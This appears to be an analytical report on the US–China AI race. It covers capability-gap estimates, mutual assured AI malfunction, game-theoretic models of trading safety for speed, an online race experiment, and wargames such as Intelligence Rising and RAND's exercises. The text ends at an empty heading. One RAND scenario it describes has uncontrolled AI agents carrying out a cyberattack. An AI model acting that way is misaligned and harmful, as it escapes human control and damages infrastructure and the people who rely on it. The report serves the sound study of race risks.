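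Sources disagree more sharply about Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes the model as practically matching Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. Businessweek had seven models build a website for a fictional coffee shop, but most got full marks for function, so the test could not show which was best. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on much harder work, exploiting flaws in a web browser.

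The United States and China look almost equal on some measures. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI report, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. That is a gap in scores, and even a small one may take many months to close.

Converting scores into months is also difficult. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 8 points on its index in 2026, or about four months. But it found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes almost seven months.

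A rival's lag is hard to measure partly because the leading score jumps with each new model, as the pseudonymous writer scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose the leading model scores 140 in January, its successor scores 150 in July, and a rival releases a model in September that scores 145. The rival is eight months behind if the lag is measured from the January model, and two months behind if it is measured from the July one. Scaling01 prefers to draw a straight line between the two leading models, which puts a score of 145 in April and makes the lag five months.

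A lag in months measures how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level. The rival may need more or less time than that to reach the leader's current level. The open-weight models AISI tested had matched frontier models from as late as February 2026, but in April two closed models made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen. AISI warned that its results could not show whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

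The tests also leave out models that developers have not released, which are the closest equivalent in an AI race to weapons hidden in a tunnel. AISI's results cover only cyberattacks, and it thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models. None of these scores measures how many chips a developer could use to train its next model.

Public figures on computing power do little to fill that gap. Epoch AI records how many calculations developers used to train each model, and how sure it is of the figure. The entry is "Unknown" for recent closed American models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are marked "Speculative". It is confident in its figure for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model. Outsiders therefore know more about how some Chinese developers trained their models than about how leading American developers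 trained theirs. Even an exact figure for one model would not show how many chips its developer owned.

All of the estimates put Chinese or open-weight models behind, usually by four to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence if several of them rely on the same tests, but it still makes it unlikely that China's released models are ahead of America's, or that they are several years behind.

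### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter each other from racing by threatening sabotage, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state appeared close to superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, perhaps through cyberattacks at first and in the extreme by destroying data centres. Expecting this, no state would try to race ahead. They thought MAIM was already the default, and that governments should make it more stable.

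Delaney considers a case where the United States is ahead and China threatens sabotage, and breaks the argument into three claims. The first is that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. The second is that China would be willing to attack American AI projects severely enough to delay them by at least six months. The third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones are true, so the probability that all three hold is about 25 percent. These figures are personal judgements, but they show that an argument can be unlikely overall even when each step is more likely than not.

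China would have to see American progress for any of this to work. Delaney thinks it probably could, because it has capable spies, American companies' security is imperfect, and a transition lasting months or years would leave time to notice. But a sudden breakthrough could surprise it. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so they might draw the wrong conclusion from accurate information.

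It is also unclear what China should look for. Computing power and training runs can grow in small steps, none of which is an obvious reason to attack. Delaney notes that vague limits can still deter, since Russia avoids some provocations without knowing exactly which would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft. China could also begin with minor sabotage to make its limits clear.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He fears a "hair-trigger" balance in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. He points out that Cold War nuclear deterrence relied on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would have to attack first, based on an estimate of its rival's progress.

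Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is on the verge of superintelligence, and that intelligence analysts would raise the alarm 90 percent of the time if it was and 10 percent of the time if it wasn't. The chance of a correct alarm is then 4.5 percent and the chance of a false one is 9.5 percent, so about two thirds of alarms would be false. A state that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a rival that posed no immediate threat.

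States could reduce false alarms by letting rivals see more of their AI projects. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might want American companies to use less than the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch their projects and, if necessary, disrupt them. But weaker security would also let rivals steal models, which would strengthen those rivals and make the balance harder to judge.

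Leaders may never act on such fears. Rendall and colleagues think many will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

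### Would a faster race be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives. Her chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. States in this period know that powerful AI may be coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. They cannot count a rival's AI capabilities as they can count missiles, and developers can copy software, hide it or reveal only part of it. Under this uncertainty, states tend to assume the worst, so they build up their own capabilities and may decide that striking early is safer. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate.

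Kreps concludes that faster development could be safer if governments could follow each other's progress through published tests, computing power and energy use. She also hopes that AGI could help leaders foresee how a crisis might unfold. Her contrast with missiles is slightly overstated, since the United States could not count Iran's missiles reliably even while bombing them. But missiles are at least an agreed unit, even when the count is wrong.

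Miles Brundage, a contributor to the same collection, considers speed itself a danger because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety. No one knows the real risks, but hypothetical figures can illustrate the disagreement. If each year of ambiguity carries a 2 percent chance of a serious crisis, the total chance is 33 percent over 20 years but only 10 percent over five. If the faster race raises the yearly risk to 8 percent, the chance over five years is 34 percent, about the same as over 20 years at the slower pace.

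Most of the benefit Kreps describes comes from openness rather than speed, and a fast race in secret could be worse than a slow one. She recognises that openness is hard to achieve, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may be at a disadvantage.

Openness also helps only if the danger comes from misjudging the rival. Proof that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage could itself be a reason to attack, so Patell and Guest see some value in uncertainty. A government that is unsure whether the United States will gain such an advantage, or whether it would use it to threaten other countries' survival, needs less reassurance to refrain from attacking than one that is certain of both.

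## What do formal models and experiments say about misjudging a rival in a race?

Whether openness makes a race safer depends on what rivals do when they learn how strong each of them is. Researchers have studied this with formal models in which developers can gain speed by giving up safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out an early model of this kind, and several later papers build on it.

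### Trading safety for speed

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

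A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the calculation is short. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives the rival a payoff of about s − Δ. If the rival lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if

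s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the rival from overtaking, which is the lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If the lead is only 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

A team that knows only its own capability can't base its safety level on its lead. With two teams and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A more capable team takes fewer risks because it is probably ahead.

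Revealing capabilities can therefore make a race either safer or more dangerous. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 2 and the stronger team has 1.5:

| Weaker team's capability | Chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability | Chance of disaster if both teams know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 0% |

In this example, disclosure lowers the risk if the lead is more than 0.75 and raises it if the lead is smaller. Two teams that learn they are close have a strong reason to skip precautions, while a team that learns it is far ahead can take every precaution and still stay ahead.

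Nobody knows in advance which kind of race disclosure will reveal, so Armstrong and colleagues averaged the risk over all possible capabilities. They also considered a case in which teams don't even know their own capability. They thought this close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Their formulas give these averages for two teams:

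| Range of capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0 to 1.44 | 0.9 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The danger is lowest in every row when teams don't know where they stand, because they then gain little by cutting safety. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that danger increases as teams know more, but they acknowledge an exception. In their formulas, if enmity is low and capability matters little compared with cutting corners, teams that know each other's capabilities take less risk than teams that know only their own.

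The effect of a wider range of capability depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes large risks only when both teams are weak. If both teams know both capabilities, the winner takes large risks whenever the two are close. Doubling the range from 2 to 4 cuts the chance that both teams are below a given level to a quarter of what it was, but it cuts the chance that they are within a given distance of each other only to about half.

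### When a lead does not guarantee victory

In Armstrong's model the slightest advantage in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. Two states have capabilities and choose safety levels as before, and each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety. State 1 then wins with probability

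exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The parameter m is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, the result is a coin toss, however far ahead one state is. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in Armstrong's model.

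Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up some safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more. They agreed with Armstrong and colleagues that states take the least risk when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. But they disagreed about what happens when a state that knows its own capability also learns its rival's. With capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, revealing the rival's capability made the race safer if m was below 6 and more dangerous if m was above 6.

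Openness makes a decisive race dangerous because two states that know they are level can both see that a small sacrifice of safety could win it. As m falls and luck matters more, the same sacrifice improves a state's chance of winning much less, and both states quickly become more careful. A state that knows only its own capability changes its choice more slowly, because it has to allow for many possible gaps, most of them too large for a small sacrifice to matter.

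The two papers disagree less than their summaries suggest. The earlier model is the extreme case of the later one, which also covers races that a trailing team can win by luck. Even in the extreme case, letting teams know each other's capabilities need not be much more dangerous. At the values Emery-Xu and colleagues used for their comparison, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49 percent whether or not the teams have this knowledge.

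Applying this to AI requires knowing how decisive the race is, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is hard to measure. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take, and American spending rose sharply. If an AI race follows the same course, openness might reduce the danger at first and increase it later.

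States can also misjudge decisiveness, although in the model both know its true value, m. A government that wrongly thinks a few more months of work will settle the race may cut corners for very little advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress could have this effect.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races, two of which involved a wrong estimate. The United States underestimated Soviet progress towards a satellite, and President Dwight Eisenhower did not treat speed as a priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he changed course, and the United States put its first satellite in orbit within four months. They treat this as an open race between close rivals. Correcting the underestimate also made the United States race harder.

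The other case is the missile gap, which they treat as a race in which each side knew only its own capability. That description doesn't quite fit, because a state in their model is unsure about its rival, whereas the US Air Force was confident in its mistaken estimate.

### Uncertain players with correct odds

In both models, states can be uncertain about a rival's capability, but they don't systematically misjudge it. A state that doesn't know its rival's capability still knows the range it could fall in and that every value in the range is equally likely. Economists call this assumption a common prior. If capabilities run from 0 to 2, the state expects a rival to have 1. It will underestimate some rivals and overestimate others, but these errors cancel out over many races. The same was true in the bargaining example, where a state thought its opponent was equally likely to be strong or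 weak, and the odds really were even.

Adding a false belief to Armstrong's model takes one change. Suppose the leader's estimate of its lead can be wrong, while the rival knows the true gap and sees the leader's mistake. With two teams and enmity of 1, the model gives these results:

| True lead | Lead the leader believes it has | Safety the leader chooses | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
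| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Leader | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Leader | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Leader | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Rival | About 40% |

A leader that overestimates its rival gives up safety unnecessarily, because it would have won anyway. The developer with a ten-month lead made this mistake when it cut its safety tests because it thought the lead was four months.

A leader that underestimates its rival chooses a safety level of 0.9 when its real lead is only 0.3. The rival can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.6, so the leader loses a race it could have won. But the chance of disaster is about 40 percent, compared with 70 percent if the leader had known its real lead. In this version of the model, overestimating a rival is therefore worse for everyone, while underestimating it harms mainly the state that makes the mistake.

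Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. The remark is limited evidence that a correct estimate would have changed what people did in a real race. Einstein had encouraged the American government to take up the subject but did not run the project, and he was speaking with hindsight. Still, few participants in a race have said so directly that they acted on a mistaken belief about a rival.

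### A false belief that justifies an attack

In the models described so far, a developer can respond to a rival only by changing its own safety level. A state might also take preventive action, such as sabotaging the rival's data centres. The following illustration uses invented numbers and is not a result from any of these papers.

Let a be a state's own strength and b its rival's, and let the state's chance of winning the race be

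a^m / (a^m + b^m)

This formula depends on the ratio of the two strengths, so 10 against 6 gives the same odds as 100 against 60. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a formula that depends on the difference between the strengths. In both, a larger m makes the race more decisive, but values of m aren't comparable between the two formulas.

Suppose the state's strength is 10, its rival's is 6 and m is 2. The state's chance of losing is 36/136, or 0.26. But its analysts estimate the rival's strength at 9, so it believes the chance is 81/181, or 0.45. It can remove this danger completely by attacking, at a loss to itself of 0.35 of the value of winning.

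| | With the true figure | With the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's strength | 6 | 9 |
| Chance of losing the race | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Value of racing on | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Value of attacking | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The state attacks because it thinks it will gain about 0.10 of the prize, when it actually gives up about 0.09. It would also have attacked with any other estimate of the rival's strength above about 7.3.

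Uncertainty alone doesn't produce this result. Suppose the analysts thought the rival's strength was equally likely to be 4 or 8. The chance of losing would be 0.14 in one case and 0.39 in the other, an average of 0.26, and the state would not attack. The state makes this mistake only if its estimate is too high overall.

As in war, a correct estimate can also justify an attack. In this example, it does if the rival's strength really is 9. The example assumes that the attack always works and that the rival can't retaliate or offer a deal. In a bargaining model of war, both sides could gain by agreeing to terms instead of fighting.

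### What other models assume about beliefs

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), leaves out differences in strength. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of developing it first. Accelerating alone improves a country's odds, but if either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because the risk of catastrophe is greater.

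Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 40, and a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a 30 percent chance of coming first. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 × 60, or 12. If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20, restraint by both countries is stable, but so is acceleration by both.

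In this second case, each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If its rival is already accelerating, the country will suffer the loss of 20 anyway, so it may as well take the gain of 12. It does better to accelerate if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that its rival is doing so. Two countries that prefer restraint could therefore race because each misjudges the other's plans. Misjudged strength can't cause a race here, since the model makes the countries equally strong. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and see the risks and benefits in the same way, and they list both assumptions as limitations of the model.

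In a repeated version of the model, two countries choose again each round until one of them develops AGI. Both might agree to restraint and threaten to accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement. The threat works only if each country can detect cheating, and in the model detection is perfect. In practice, a false alarm could end the agreement for good. If there were a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the agreement would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, even if nobody cheated.

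Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China as choosing between cooperation and sabotage. It also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth but the countries sabotage each other. Sabotage is the better choice for each country whatever its rival does, so the outcome is bad even if neither misjudges the other. Root found that the incentives became worse when he added destabilising new weapons, repeated play or the option of a pre-emptive strike. Adding risks that build up over time and threaten both countries could make cooperation possible.

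*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. Two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists agree that it is safe. In the model, two states of different strength each choose to pause or race, and a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. The choice depends on the gap in capability, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

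Depending on these values, both states pause, both race, each pauses only if the other does, or the leader pauses while the weaker state races. Both states know the gap and agree on the cost. Roussel and colleagues suggest that future work study uncertainty about the gap and differing beliefs about the cost. They expect that more uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium easier to sustain.

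A false belief about the gap between two states could lead the stronger one to race when it should pause. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice, a safe loss is worth nothing, and losing control would be three times as bad as a safe win is good. At the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot, their formulas imply that the leader should pause whatever its rival does. If it wrongly believes the two states are level, it will pause only if it expects its rival to pause. The weaker state prefers to race, so a leader that makes this mistake but correctly predicts its rival's choice will race too.

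*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state would use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. The weaker state holds back unless it catches up if hostility is moderate or it is far behind. If hostility is high and the weaker state is fairly close, it gambles on the risky technology to get ahead, and the danger falls if it draws level. The most dangerous rival may therefore be one slightly behind, whereas in Armstrong's model the danger is greatest when the two teams are exactly level.

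Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work for the claim that a state invests too much in speed when it overestimates its rival. But they also say it assumes that everyone knows everyone's capability. Such a model can show how a state would respond to a stronger rival, but no state in it can misjudge its rival's strength.

Misjudging the gap could also undermine an agreement. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) considered a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the weaker state agrees not to develop a particular technology. When the rewards for coming first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap falls within certain limits. Rivals who misjudged the gap might reject a pact that would have worked, or sign one that would soon collapse.

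### An experiment in which players could see their rival

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* how people behaved in a simplified race. They recruited participants through an online research platform and analysed data from 338 of them. Each participant ran a company and competed against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round whatever the opponent did.

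The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player with more steps won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, but risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

A single unsafe choice could greatly raise a player's average score. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 percent. Two players who always choose safe development tie and get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins by half a step but has a 10 percent chance of a setback, and so averages about 99 points. The other player can restore the tie by also making one unsafe choice.

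Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the results did not support them. They expected players to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but in both groups about 56 percent of choices after the first round were unsafe. They also expected a player's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. In the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which the researchers added later, players made unsafe choices 64 percent of the time.

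They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had. For a player who had just chosen safe development, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.9, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. In the type of analysis they had planned in advance, the effect was smaller and not quite statistically significant.

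The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safe development, players who were behind were more likely than players who were ahead to switch to unsafe development. This result was barely statistically significant when Fernández Domingos and Han accounted for each player's first move, and not significant when they didn't. In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations do not show what caused a player's choice.

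The experiment did not test what players do when they misjudge a rival's position. After each round, they could see their opponent's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress in the race. They could be wrong about what the opponent would do next or when the race would end, but not about who was ahead, so any player who chose unsafe development because they were behind had judged their position correctly.

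If real developers also copy a rival's last move, misreading that move could lead to repeated unsafe development. Suppose two such developers have both been choosing safe development, and one mistakes the other's safe move for an unsafe one. It responds with an unsafe move, which the other copies in the next round while the first returns to safe development. The two keep taking turns at unsafe development until another mistake breaks the pattern. Players in the experiment could not misread a move in this way because their screens showed them what the rival had done.

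A version of the experiment could test misestimation by showing players an estimate of their opponent's position instead of the exact position. Among players who were two steps ahead, some would receive a report that they were level and others would receive the correct figure. If those with the wrong report chose unsafe development more often, the difference would come from the estimate, because both groups would have the same real lead.

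## What have wargames of an AI race shown?

Players in the online race experiment could always see who was ahead. In some wargames of an AI race, a team can hide its research, steal a rival's research or attack, so its rivals can be wrong about who is ahead.

Accounts of these games include sabotage, invasion and even nuclear war. But an account is evidence about misjudgment only if the players who escalated were wrong about their rival's progress. They may instead have judged it correctly, or been told it by the person running the game.

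### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise that grew out of role-play sessions by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge in 2017. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three of the exercise's designers ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Four teams play the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Most games have 8 to 12 players, with two or three on a team. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, described in its own words, and decides where to direct its AI research. All the teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and the facilitator then works out the results.

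In the game, AI progress follows a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries make others possible. It has two branches, one for models of language and the world and one for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The fourth and highest level is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which includes AGI. Each team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe, and one unsafe system is enough to make the game end badly.

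The game therefore has a countable measure of each team's strength, which a real AI race lacks. The facilitator knows how far each team has climbed the tree and its research capacity, which covers researchers, data and computing power. Other teams see only part of this, because a team can keep its actions and research secret, but they can try to learn more by hacking or by bribing its employees. The rules set no fixed list of actions, so teams may also sabotage research, blockade a country or go to war. The facilitator decides what happens, using scores for diplomatic, military and cyber power and often a roll of the dice.

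### Attacks by the team in second place

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few" games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from reaching the top of the technology tree. The attacker was usually a government working with a domestic company. In their example, China and Tencent learn from published research or by hacking that Alphabet is pursuing radically transformative AI, and they launch a joint cyber operation to halt the project or steal the technology.

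Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) summarises the finding by saying that governments that "see themselves as falling behind" sometimes turn to military action. That description could include a government that is wrong about its position. But a runner-up really is behind, and the attackers in the example had discovered a real project. They correctly judged who was ahead, though they may have misjudged how soon the leader would finish.

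The facilitators think runner-up states attack because they fear what will happen after the race. Without a treaty protecting its independence, a state may see a rival's deployment of such powerful AI as a threat to its existence. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and here accurate intelligence could make an attack more likely. The facilitators came to believe that an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to a good outcome. Over the years, they also grew more worried that an AI race could lead to direct military conflict.

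A list of attacks can hide the effect of misjudgement. Suppose leaders run secret projects in 40 games. Their rivals discover 20 of these projects and attack 10 of those. In the other 20 games, the rivals underestimate the leader and do nothing. If they would have attacked half of those projects had they known about them, their ignorance prevented ten attacks. The list would include only attacks by rivals who judged the leader correctly, so misjudgement would seem not to matter.

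The opposite mistake would be to attack because of a false alarm, when the rival has no such project or is years from finishing it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not include this mistake in their list of recurring patterns.

When the teams published all their research, the companies also almost always tried to advance as fast as possible. This fits the formal models in which developers who can see that they are close give up safety for speed. But the facilitators do not compare these games with more secretive ones, so it is unclear from their observation whether openness made the companies race harder.

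### Thefts that the victim did not notice

Theft provides better evidence that players misjudged their rivals' strength. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the theft of AI models or research secrets as one of the most common events in the games. The victims often didn't discover it until late in the game, when they found that a rival could match work that had taken them several turns.

Suppose Alphabet has reached the third level of the tree and Tencent the second. China secretly steals Alphabet's research and passes it to Tencent. The two companies are now equal, but Alphabet still believes it is a level ahead. A team that judges its rivals only by what they publish will tend to underestimate them, because hidden research and stolen secrets can only add to a rival's real progress. The error is therefore systematic, as misestimation requires.

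Whether the error causes escalation is less clear. When a theft changed the balance on the final turn, the teams sometimes attacked each other and sometimes negotiated. In other games nobody reacted, and both sides went on to deploy their systems. A victim that attacked would have been responding to the truth, which it had just learned. Its earlier mistake may have mattered by leaving its systems poorly defended and giving it little time to find another response.

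Theft also changes the real balance between the teams. If each system has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance of a bad ending from an unsafe system is 30 percent when only Alphabet deploys one. It rises to 51 percent if the theft allows Tencent to deploy one too, even if Alphabet notices the theft at once. To isolate the effect of the mistake, a researcher would have to compare thefts that victims detected immediately with thefts they detected late.

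Secrecy may also explain why building up cyber power tended to destabilise games more than building up armed forces. The facilitators suggest that teams have to build armies in public but can often build cyber power in private. If so, rivals would be more likely to underestimate a team's cyber power. But the facilitators also observed that players thought cyberattacks broke fewer norms than military attacks, so players may simply have been more willing to launch cyberattacks.

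Broken agreements may also have led teams to misjudge their rivals. In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one did not. Hasty agreements often broke down this way, with cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes. A team that trusted the agreement would have misjudged the cheater's intentions and therefore its progress, but the facilitators do not report whether the other teams trusted the agreement or expected cheating.

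### Chips and Taiwan

Some of the most serious escalations were over computing power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in about a third of the more recent games, China's main reason for acting against Taiwan was the island's chip industry, and Chinese forces invaded to seize the factories. Controlling the factories would help China and hold back American companies even if China had misjudged their progress.

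TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris that began to escalate within an hour. The 12 players included former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The announcement is evidence of how the moderator expected China to react, but it does not show that either team had misjudged the other's progress.

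### What the facilitators recorded

After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and rating how prominent eleven themes had been, such as espionage and military threats. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Facilitators also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. The three facilitators each reread their own forms and listed their answers to three broad questions. They then grouped the answers together in a discussion led by a colleague who had not run any of the games.

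For many games, the findings therefore depend on memory, in some cases of games played almost four years earlier. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use phrases such as "quite a few games" without giving a count. They also do not describe any record of how far each team thought its rivals had got, which a test of misestimation would need most.

The same three people designed the game, ran it and helped write the paper, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They also shared lessons between games, so their three sets of impressions are not independent. The players were mostly young, well educated and fairly affluent people in Europe and North America. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very interested in the risks of AI.

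At least 39 of the games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. The players were therefore better informed than most people, but they may also have had similar ideas about how a race would go. Many were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Like the Americans who played North Vietnam in the Sigma games, they could misjudge how the other side would behave, with no one in the room able to correct them.

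### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND uses simulations with a different format to prepare American officials for crises involving advanced AI. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes hundreds of them. Girven, who works at RAND, explains that they are meant to prepare people, by finding out which decisions and plans a government might need, rather than to predict events.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players advise the US president, and no team plays China. A facilitator playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, staff members present courses of action, and the players recommend one.

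In the first turn of RAND's scenario, the players receive American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for direct government support after passing a performance threshold that it claims is AGI. The scenario therefore fixes both countries' progress in advance, and the players' decisions in the first turn do not change a rival's plans.

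The players did not have to accept either claim. They discussed the need to judge whether the timetable for China's programme was realistic and whether the American company really had AGI. But if one adviser thought China would succeed in a year and another thought it would need five, nothing in the two turns could show who was right, so an observer could not call either estimate a mistake.

The players had the same report on China but disagreed about what to do. Those who cared more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter its progress or speed up America's, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures.

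These players seem to have disagreed about the value of a lead at least as much as about China's strength. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had to respond, which depended on how they defined AGI. Two advisers could therefore appear to disagree about China's progress when they only meant different things by "AGI".

Other Day After AGI scenarios have less to do with a rival's strength. In one that RAND describes, the players deal with a cyberattack and learn, about a week later in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. An adviser who blamed China in the first week would have been wrong about who attacked, not about how strong China was.

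RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China exploits American anger about AI's safety and its effect on jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The players struggled to work out who was responsible quickly enough to respond, but their uncertainty did not cause China's attacks, which the scenario's writers had chosen before anyone played.

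### Breakwater and other games

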